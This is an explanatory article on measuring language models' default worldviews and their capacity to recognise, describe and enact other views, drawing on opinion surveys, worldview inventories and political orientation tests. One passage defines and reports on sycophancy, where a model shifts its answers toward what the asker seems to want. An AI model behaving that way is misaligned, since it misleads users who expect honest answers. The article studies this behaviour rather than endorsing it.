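# What a language model knows about a worldview and which worldview it adopts by default

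## Knowing a view and holding it by default

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. When people ask these models contested questions about gun laws, family duties or whether the world is a safe place, the replies often favour one side. The same model can usually lay out the other side if asked. Researchers measure both which view a model expresses when nobody specifies one and how well it handles other views. The default view affects what millions of people read without asking for it, and the model's handling of other views determines whether a user who wants one can get it.

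### One question, four prompts

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks the public questions like this one: how much does the ease of buying a gun legally contribute to gun violence? Respondents pick one of four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", or decline to answer. Gun-rights supporters tend towards "not at all", and a researcher might want to know how a model handles their view.

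A model's *default answer* is the one it gives when the prompt names no perspective, role or asker. The simplest such prompt contains only the question and its answer options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of prompt to collect default answers to 1,498 Pew questions.

To test *recognition*, the researcher adds a short statement of the gun-rights view and asks which of the listed answers expresses it, so the model only has to match the statement to an answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use questions with two options, one for each side of a disagreement over values, and tell the model that the task "is not a question about your own preference". They count a question as recognised only if the model picks the right option for both sides. If they tested only one side, a model that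 always picks the same option would pass whenever that option was the right one.

*Description* is a third-person report of how a group would answer, such as how most gun-rights supporters would respond or what percentage of them would choose each option. *Enactment* is a first-person answer from a view that the prompt assigns, as in "answer as a gun-rights supporter". The usual method is *persona prompting*, which tells the model what kind of person to answer as. Santurkar and colleagues told the model directly to pretend to be a Democrat, and also assigned a party affiliation indirectly by placing it in an earlier survey answer or a short biography. Dierking and colleagues assign a principle instead of a person and order the model to follow it even when the model would otherwise recommend something else. A model's *steerability* is how faithfully it enacts a view when instructed to.

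Success on one of these four tasks does not guarantee success on another. A model's default is weak evidence of how it does on the other tasks, because a model without instructions still has to answer somehow. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan. Recognition is easier than description in one respect, because the prompt supplies the possible answers. A person may recognise which of two sentences comes from a libertarian without knowing how many libertarians favour a carbon tax.

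Describing a group's view also differs from enacting it because members of the group disagree. An accurate description of gun-rights supporters includes the minority who do blame easy access to guns, but a model answering as a supporter has to take one position, and it may play a caricature even if it can report the percentages correctly. It may also decline to speak in the first person for a view that it readily describes. A default answer that matches a group's view does not prove that the model can recognize the view, because a model can give the gun-rights answer every time and be unable to identify which group holds it.

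### Three patterns and what they mean for a user

The figures in this table are invented. Each model answers 100 questions on gun policy, choosing between a gun-rights answer and a gun-control answer. The first column counts the gun-rights answers each model gives by default. The other columns count the questions on which the model recognises both sides, those on which it correctly reports what most gun-rights supporters would choose, and those on which it gives the gun-rights answer when told to answer as a gun-rights supporter.

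| Invented model | Default | Recognition | Description | Enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and enacts the view, does not adopt it | 5 | 97 | 92 | 94 |
| Describes the view, does not enact it | 5 | 95 | 90 | 18 |
| No longer recognises the view | 5 | 7 | 12 | 6 |

The three would score the same on a test of default answers alone. A user who already favours gun control might never notice a difference between them, but other users would.

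A debate coach who wants a gun-rights speech can get one by asking the model that knows and enacts the view. The model's default is a problem for people who do not ask, because they get the gun-control answer 95 times in 100 and may mistake it for the neutral one.

The model that describes a view but doesn't argue from it is adequate for someone who wants a briefing on what gun-rights supporters think. It is inadequate for the debate coach, or for a gun owner who wants help drafting a letter to a legislator. An open refusal is the less harmful failure, because the user at least knows to look elsewhere. They may not notice when a speech returns to the gun-control side halfway through.

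The model that no longer recognises the view is the worst of the three for anyone trying to learn about it. When asked for the gun-rights answer, it gives the gun-control answer and labels it gun-rights, and only a reader who already knows the view can catch the mistake. Rewording the request is also less likely to help, since the model can't identify which answer fits the request.

### How a model comes to give an answer

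*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a language model, in the strict sense, as a function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot is a larger system that uses those probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. People commonly call both "language models".

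Researchers can read a model's opinions directly from these *next-token probabilities*. Suppose that after the gun question a model gives probability 0.30 to the letter A, 0.10 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and 0.10 to E, the option to decline. The remaining 0.40 is spread over tokens that are not answers. Santurkar and colleagues ignore the non-answers, set E aside, and divide each of the other four probabilities by their total of 0.50, which gives 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. This is the model's *opinion distribution*, which they can compare with the percentages from a human survey. They report *refusal* separately, as E's share of the total for all five options, here 0.10 out of 0.60, or about 17%. In ordinary conversation, a refusal is any reply in which the model declines to answer.

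Developers build a language model in two stages. During pre-training it learns to predict the next token in books, articles, code and forum threads, and the result is a *base model*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires modelling the people in those texts, including their goals and opinions, so a base model can continue either a conservative's speech or a socialist's. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Marks and colleagues propose that it does so largely by refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can simulate. If so, a default answer is the Assistant's answer, and a persona prompt produces a different character's answer. They are unsure how complete this account is.

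Three methods of post-training are relevant below. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers show the model prompts with target answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving far from the original language model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

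After training, a model's replies still depend on context. Part of that context may be a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message and is usually written by whoever runs the application. The user's own words also affect the reply, and one such effect is *sycophancy*. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) takes a popular definition from Sharma and colleagues, in which sycophancy is a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. A contested question may have no agreed true answer, so a slightly wider definition is more useful there, namely shifting an answer toward what the asker seems to want.

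Sycophancy and enactment can produce the same words. A conservative reply may be flattery if the user wrote "I am a conservative; what do you think?", but it is obedience if the user wrote "You are a conservative; what do you think?", which assigns the model a role. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the two by varying the user's stated identity both with and without an assigned role. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, treat sycophancy as an unwanted change of stance under social pressure and instead study changes that a prompt openly invites.

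### Capability and propensity

The four measures rest on a general distinction in AI evaluation between *capability*, which is what a system can do, and *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can find the best allocation of staff to tasks but regularly produces a worse one because it favours one gender.

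They also give the difference a mathematical form. A standard model of test performance sets the probability of success at σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* the difficulty of the item, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves,

σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)),

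and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is now likely only if θ, the strength of the tendency, lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, so both miss the best option from opposite sides.

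A model's default answer reflects a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists values such as tradition, security and self-direction among its 28 propensities, alongside risk aversion and extraversion. No degree of lean toward gun control counts as top performance, and the acceptable range is presumably narrower for a civics tutor than for a campaign's chatbot.

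Recognition and description are mostly capabilities, so a higher score means that the model knows more about the view. Enactment involves both capability and propensity, because the model must be able to find the right answer and must also tend to give it when told to. Dierking and colleagues separate capability from propensity by comparing recognition and enactment on the same question. If the model recognises both sides but does not follow the instruction, they call it a "won't" failure. If it can do neither, they call it a "can't" failure. The comparison assumes that the model cooperates with the recognition question, which is plausible for a neutral matching task but not certain. Liu and Ren test whether a model takes a stance when invited to. They classify this as a propensity and warn that a higher score is not always better.

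### Worldviews and beliefs

Researchers have applied these measures to three kinds of content, together called "worldview". Political opinions are the most familiar kind, and large surveys such as Pew's provide human answers for comparison. Cultural values are broader preferences about how to live. Dierking and colleagues test them with CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, based on six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's work. One dimension ranges from group loyalty to individual autonomy.

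The third kind concerns what the world is like. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, reserve the word "worldview" for this kind, which they define as beliefs about what reality is and how it works. They give models an 18-item psychological inventory on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which has a human baseline of 5,171 adults. They also ask 42 questions on topics such as human nature, free will and the purpose of life. These questions have no human baseline, so the answers can show where models agree with one another but not whether they differ from people.

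The word "belief" needs more care. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but notes that they still may not be beliefs, since not every state that carries information is one. Shanahan finds it misleading to say that a bare next-token function, which is entirely passive, has beliefs, but less misleading as the system around it becomes able to act. Santurkar and colleagues deny that models have opinions of their own and treat their answers as reflecting the people who shaped the models.

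Researchers can measure a model's answers without first settling these questions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "believe" in a functional sense. A model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps explain and predict what it does. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-beliefs" for a similar purpose. Attributing a belief in this functional sense is a modest claim, but it can still fail. If a model describes the world as dangerous on a questionnaire and then gives advice suited to a safe one, attributing the belief to it hasn't helped predict what it does outside the questionnaire.

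### Every default has a prompt

A model gives a default answer only in response to a prompt, and the prompts that researchers call neutral differ. Santurkar and colleagues supply only the question and its options. Dierking and colleagues add a system prompt to introduce a questionnaire on cultural values, forbid the model to assume a nationality or life story, and ask for "the perspective you would normally take". Liu and Ren ask for the model's "take" in 80 to 150 words of prose. Even the simplest wording may contain hints about who is asking.

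How much the prompt affects a model's answers depends on the test. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues set the system prompt to "You are a philosopher", scores on the 18-item inventory did not change, but some answers to the longer survey did. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put each political question in three paraphrases and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Every model changed sides at least once, and a Mistral model did so in 11 cases. Reversals were relatively rare on topics where the models agreed with one another.

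Liu and Ren show a subtler shift, in how much of a reply expresses a stance. They asked the model GLM-5 about the value of experts in policy decisions and had two other models sort the sentences of each reply into reported fact and the speaker's own stance. Stance made up 37.5% of the sorted sentences under the neutral prompt, 40% when the prompt asked for a personal position, and 60% when the asker called the answer clear-cut and invited the model to agree or disagree. This is a single illustrative item, so it doesn't show how large such shifts usually are. But a claim that a model "leans left by default" is always about the model together with a prompt, so two studies can report different defaults for the same model without either being wrong.

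## Measuring the default with opinion surveys

A model's default answer is hard to interpret without human answers to compare it with, and opinion surveys supply them. For example, if a model picks "a fair amount" on Pew's gun question, that could put it to the left or right of the public, depending on what the public picks. Surveys also supply questions that specialists have tested on people and reworded until most respondents understand them the same way.

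### How OpinionQA surveys a model

Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people in the United States. The polls cover topics including guns, race, privacy, family life and trust in science, and roughly 2,500 to 10,200 people answered each one. Pew also records each respondent's age, income, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could work out how people in each of 60 groups answered, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

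The researchers edited the questions as little as they could. Because the model received each question alone, they rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on an earlier answer. For each of the remaining 1,498 questions, they gave the model the options in Pew's order and calculated its opinion distribution from the probabilities of the option letters, as in the gun example earlier. They then compared this distribution with the share of people who chose each option, leaving out refusals by both the model and the respondents.

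An opinion distribution of this kind is called a *log-probability distribution* because model providers report these probabilities as logarithms. A single query gives the whole distribution, whereas a researcher collecting written answers would have to ask many times. But OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens and AI21's only the 10 most likely, so when an option letter was missing, the researchers filled in the highest probability it could have had. Also, for some models, much of the probability went to tokens that weren't answers. The option letters together held at least 30% of the probability on average, and considerably more in models trained on human feedback.

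### The Wasserstein distance and the alignment score

Comparing the two distributions requires a measure of distance. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". The first model is closer to the public. But if the measure only counts the probability a model gives to answers nobody in the survey chose, both models are equally far off, because that probability is 100% for each.

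Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as piles of sand on a row of evenly spaced spots, one for each option. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of steps it travels. For ordered options there is a simple formula. Let *F*(*k*) be the total share on the first *k* of *N* options. Then

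*W* = |*F*₁(1) − *F*₂(1)| + |*F*₁(2) − *F*₂(2)| + … + |*F*₁(*N* − 1) − *F*₂(*N* − 1)|.

A model might split its answers evenly between the first two of four options, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), while the public splits evenly across all four, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The running totals over the first three options are 0.5, 1 and 1 for the model and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the public. The differences are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to a distance of 1. If the model's answers were piles of sand, matching the public would mean moving a quarter of the sand two steps, from the first option to the third, and another quarter two steps, from the second to the fourth.

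The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, when everyone is at one end and the model at the other. Dividing by it and subtracting from 1 gives a score for the question:

score = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1).

In the example this is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The *alignment score* is the average over all questions and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. "Alignment" here only means agreement with a particular group of people, not whether a model is safe.

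Very different disagreements can produce the same score. A model that always answers "a fair amount" when the public always answers "a great deal" also gets 0.67. Its answer is always one step off, whereas the model in the worked example leaves out the views of half the public. Almost any model also tends to score higher with groups that split evenly, so a high score with one group is hard to interpret on its own. Options such as "neither" often come last in the list although they belong in the middle, so the researchers give them the average position of the other options.

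### Base and post-trained models in 2023

The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs that are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Every one of the 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the models did. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.791 for agreement with the public, compared with 0.865 for the least typical group and 0.949 for the average group. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

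OpenAI's later models matched the public's opinions less well than davinci did, even though they were trained on human feedback, which is partly meant to bring models closer to what people want. The base models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, many of them not religious. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, which suggests that the details of post-training matter.

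The liberal lean is an average across topics. On religion, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues also found that, for every model, the group closest to it overall was the closest group on only a fairly low share of individual topics. All nine models matched the opinions of some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

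text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a level of agreement that no large group of voters reaches. The researchers sharpened each political group's answer distribution until nearly all of it sat on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were much more like the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates than like those groups' actual distributions. This is an early example of *default collapse*, the concentration of a model's default answers on one perspective.

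A study that compared only the most common answers would have missed the loss of less common ones. Suppose that 60% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second and 10% the third, while a model always chooses the first. The most common answers match, but the alignment score is 0.83, because the model never gives the answers that the other 40% chose.

Shuffling the answer options or adding instructions to the prompt lowered all the scores a little but left the ranking of models largely the same. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved its match with that group, but only modestly.

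### Default answers compared across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a research project that asks people in many countries about politics, religion, family and morality.

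The study tested one Anthropic model, which had been trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a short list of written principles. Most of the pre-training text was in English and most of the people who gave feedback were North American, but some of the principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US, so it was not obvious in advance whose opinions it would express.

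They also measure similarity differently, as 1 minus the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options. With base-2 logarithms, the worked example above scores 0.44 on this measure. A model that splits its answers between the two extremes, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), also scores 0.44 against the evenly split public, although its alignment score is 0.83 and the worked example's is 0.67. So scores from the two studies are not comparable, even though both run from 0 to 1.

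Given only the survey questions, the model produced answers most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but its answers could still differ widely from theirs. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, about 40 percentage points below the 41.2% of Americans who chose it. The shares were higher still among Turks (48.67%) and Russians (83.08%).

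Durmus and colleagues then prefaced each survey item by asking how someone from a given country would respond. This asks the model to describe other people's views, so it no longer measures the default. For the six countries they tried, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country named. On individual items, however, the model sometimes overshot. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When the prompt asked about someone from Russia, that rose to 73.9%, about 43 points too high. The model chose "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, though 42.1% of Russians choose that answer. Its written explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity.

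In the third condition, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, and native speakers on the research team checked the translations. The prompts did not name a country. The model's answers did not most closely match those of people who speak the language. When asked in Russian, for example, it still gave answers more like those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like those of Russians.

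On one survey question, the model could report the majority view in Turkey but did not adopt it when the question was in Turkish. The question was whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests or whether the government should be able to stop them. When the English prompt was about how someone from Turkey would answer, the model predicted that most Turks would let the government intervene, and 57% of Turkish respondents do choose that option. When the question was in Turkish and mentioned no country, the model chose free speech and defended it as a basic human right.

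### What changes with the language

Later work seems at first to contradict the translation result. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey items in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Two different models answering in the same language tended to give more similar answers than one model answering in two languages.

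But a model's answers can change with the language of the question without getting closer to the answers of people who speak that language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately, using 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages and human answers from 13 countries. The first column of figures below gives the average gap between a model's default answers in English and the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap. The second shows how much the model's answers changed when the question was in the local language. The third shows whether that change moved them closer to (positive) or further from (negative) the answers of people interviewed in that language.

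| Model | Gap with English default | Size of change with language | Movement towards speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 | 0.137 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 | 0.128 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 | 0.128 | −0.034 |

All four models' answers changed, but only Gemini's moved closer on average, and only slightly. Gemini also gave no usable answer about 15% of the time, so its figures cover fewer questions. On this evidence, the 2023 finding still holds for much newer models: a user who writes in Russian or Arabic gets somewhat different answers, but they aren't reliably more typical of Russian or Arabic speakers.

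Comparing the gaps in the first column with the OpinionQA scores doesn't show that models have got worse, because Wedgwood and colleagues compare one chosen answer with a whole population, and a single answer can't match people who disagree. If people split evenly across four ordered options, the smallest possible gap for a single answer is 0.33. Real populations are rarely that divided, but the method still accounts for some of the gap in the table. The ranking of the models is a little more informative, since they were all limited to a single answer.

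*The Economist* (2026) gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models for its article *AI models' values are very different from most people's*. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite this analysis as a forerunner of their own study.

### Beliefs about the world

The questions in the Pew and World Values Survey questionnaires are mostly about policies, institutions and morals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues instead studied how models describe the world as a whole. They tested eight models from six developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Their first instrument was the Primals Inventory, the 18-item questionnaire with a baseline of 5,171 adults. Each item is a statement, and the model must pick one of six replies, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (5), a format called *forced choice*. The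 researchers used the model's written reply instead of token probabilities. They gave each model the questionnaire ten times, with each item in a fresh conversation.

| Scale | Example of an item | Human mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "I tend to see the world as pretty safe." | 2.88 (0.91) |
| Enticing | "In life, there's way more beauty than ugliness." | 3.83 (0.77) |
| Alive | "What happens in the world is meant to happen." | 3.01 (1.15) |
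| Good (combines 15 of the 18 items) | | 3.35 (0.73) |

As a group, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales, with the largest gap on Alive and the smallest on Enticing. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, scoring close to the human mean on Good, Safe and Enticing. GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores on Good and Safe. The models differed from one another less than people do. Rewording all 18 items changed the models' scale scores by only 0.15 points on average, so the result does not depend on the exact phrasing.

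Lopez-Sola and colleagues call this a darker worldview. That description fits the Safe scale fairly well but is less convincing for Alive, where the gap is largest. A model gets a low Alive score by denying that events happen for a reason, which many cheerful people would also deny. Another Alive item asks whether events often seem to happen in order to help the respondent, and it is unclear what a language model's answer would refer to. The human sample is also limited because its members chose to take part and most were English speakers in the US.

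The second instrument, the 42-question worldview survey, offers 119 positions. The models were unanimous on 53 of them, meaning that either every model endorsed the position in all ten rounds or no model ever did. All eight described human nature as shaped by both biology and environment, the social and political order as unjust, and harmony as the right relation to nature. They disagreed on questions such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism.

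Agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than agreement among eight people, because the models share much of their training data and many of their training methods. Two rounds with the same model gave different selections on 13% of questions, compared with 22% for rounds with two different models. A small difference between two models on a single question is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

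To look for the source of the gap with humans, the researchers gave the Primals Inventory to a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and to Meta's post-trained version of it. The base model's scores all fell inside the human range except Enticing, which was slightly below it. The post-trained model scored about the same on Enticing but significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive, where it was close to the other eight models. As in the OpinionQA result, the post-trained model was further from people than the base model was.

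The comparison covers only one pair of models, and some of the base model's apparent normality may be noise. A model that answered at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is within one standard deviation of the human mean on Safe and Alive and just below that range on Good. The base model's answers also varied more from round to round, which is why the researchers gave it twenty rounds instead of ten. But it probably wasn't answering at random, because it came close to the human range on Enticing, where random answers would average well below that range.

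The researchers also tested how stable these answers are by adding one sentence that told the model it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. On the Primals Inventory, the first two identities had no effect and the two tax accountant identities had only small effects. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the role of the accountant who helps evade taxes every time it replied.) The effects were larger on the worldview survey. The philosopher identity increased agreement that reality is spiritual, and the ordinary tax accountant identity increased support for hierarchical authority. The accountant who helps evade taxes changed the most answers.

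Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that primal beliefs behave more like stable dispositions, while the worldview survey is more sensitive to the model's assigned role. That is plausible, but a job title has little bearing on whether the world is safe. A 171-word prompt about contemplative ideas such as mindfulness and boundless care did raise the Safe and Alive scores, and 60 messages of open-ended conversation between two copies of a model raised the scores on all four scales. The default on the Primals Inventory is steady when the prompt changes only the model's role, but much less steady when it changes the subject of the conversation.

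### Should a model match a population?

All of these scores compare a model with a human population, but the researchers do not treat a perfect match as the goal. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe to help people notice when a model represents a group badly, and warn against optimising for it as a benchmark. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of cultural representation, and Wedgwood and colleagues write that matching survey answers does not make a model morally or politically correct.

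No model can match everyone, which is one reason for caution. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two groups can't be greater than the sum of their distances from the model. A model's alignment scores with two groups can therefore add up to at most 1 plus the groups' score with each other. If Democrats and Republicans scored 0.80 with each other on some set of questions, a model could score 0.90 with both, or 0.95 with one and 0.85 with the other, but it couldn't score 0.95 with both. Someone has to decide which group's match counts for more, and that decision can't be based on the score alone. The same problem arises between countries and within them, since a national average hides disagreements among citizens.

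The questions also differ in what a match would mean. OpinionQA includes an item on whether organic fruit and vegetables are better for one's health than conventionally grown ones. There is evidence on this, so a model that reproduced the public's mistakes in the right proportions would score well but inform people badly. A faithful copy of public opinion would also include its prejudices. Other items cover how often respondents worry about their debts and how well the words "physically strong" describe them. A model has no debts or body, so it is unclear what a good match on these items would show. For this reason, Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about respondents' own lives, such as their health and life satisfaction.

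Even on a pure question of values, it is unclear whether users would benefit from a model that matches the public. Suppose the public splits 50–50 on a policy. A model that argued for it in half of its conversations and against it in the other half would match the public, but each user would hear only one side, chosen at random. The score is also calculated one question at a time, so a model could match the public on every question and still give a combination of answers that hardly any real person gives, such as favouring both much lower taxes and much higher spending.

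There is still a good case for measuring the match. If millions of people get default answers from the same few models, it matters that those answers resemble the views of educated liberals more than those of elderly churchgoers, whatever the ideal turns out to be. A low score with one group is a reason to look at the individual questions behind it. Some differences will be defensible, as on a question with a factual answer, and others will reflect views that the model leaves out for no good reason. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that these results come from multiple-choice answers, and that it is unclear whether the same leanings appear in ordinary conversations with a model.

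## Political tests and open-ended questions

A political orientation test turns a set of answers into a position on a map or a match with a party. Voters can understand a result like "close to the Social Democrats" more easily than an alignment score of 0.79. But the test only works if the model picks a side on nearly every question, and many models do that only when pressed. Several groups have therefore started to score models' answers to open-ended questions.

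### How a test places a model

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". The respondent can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. The website calculates two weighted sums, one placing the respondent between left and right on economics and the other between libertarian and authoritarian on social questions. Negative numbers mean left and libertarian. Quite different sets of answers can produce the same position. A model lands near the centre if its strong left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, and also if its mild ones do.

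Voting-advice questionnaires allow models to be compared with real parties. Election candidates respond to statements about current issues, and voters respond to the same statements to find out which candidates agree with them. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues collected answers to two Danish questionnaires, for the 2022 and 2026 elections, from models in the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all the models were at or to the left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

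In a second experiment, the Danish team built fictitious voters from the candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Liberal Alliance is a free-market party of the right, so a left-wing lean can't explain all of this. The task is closer to recognition, since the chatbot has to match a set of views to the party that holds them, and it may fail because it knows little about Danish parties. Brandl points out that developers train most chatbots mostly on English-language, typically American sources.

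*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the US think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and two products of conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Each took the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into types, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The prompt asked for "a sense of your preferences" and told the chatbot to choose one of the options. If a chatbot refused, the instruction was repeated up to five times. Each chatbot answered every question three times, and its most frequent answer was kept.

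The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, apart from Grok, which had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier studies. Pew's quiz, however, classified Grok as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search scored as liberal on both tests, although it cited only a handful of conservative outlets. Arya was the most conservative of the seven, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed between repeats. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 had regularly answered, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused despite several nudges, and sometimes said it was picking an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted.

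Grok's two results make it hard to treat either quiz as a general measure of a model's politics. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many different tests, but it treats its own results only as positions on that one test. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that one axis is too few. In their audit, closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with public weights, a difference that a single left–right score could hide.

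### What happens when a model doesn't have to choose

The repeated instruction in the Brookings test is an example of a practice that Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already criticised in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only under pressure is poor evidence of what it does by default, whereas some of those studies described such prompts as a way to bring out a model's true leanings.

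The researchers first gave ten models the statements and the four options without requiring them to choose, and counted an answer as valid if it picked one option. Three of the four GPT models and a model called Zephyr gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, but it usually discussed the statement anyway. Sixty-three gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were outright refusals.

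Next they added one of four demands, starting with "Only answer with the label" and ending with a threat that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The same demand worked very differently from model to model:

- The early Mistral model gave a valid answer every time, whichever demand it received.
- The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time.
- The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included a threat.
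- The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the four.

The researchers tested small changes in wording on the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, by replacing the opening question, "What is your opinion on the following proposition", with nine close paraphrases. When they asked Mistral how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", its coordinates moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) after a similar change. Both shifts are larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. On this evidence, the test can show which way a model leans but not how far, and it can't support a ranking of models with similar scores.

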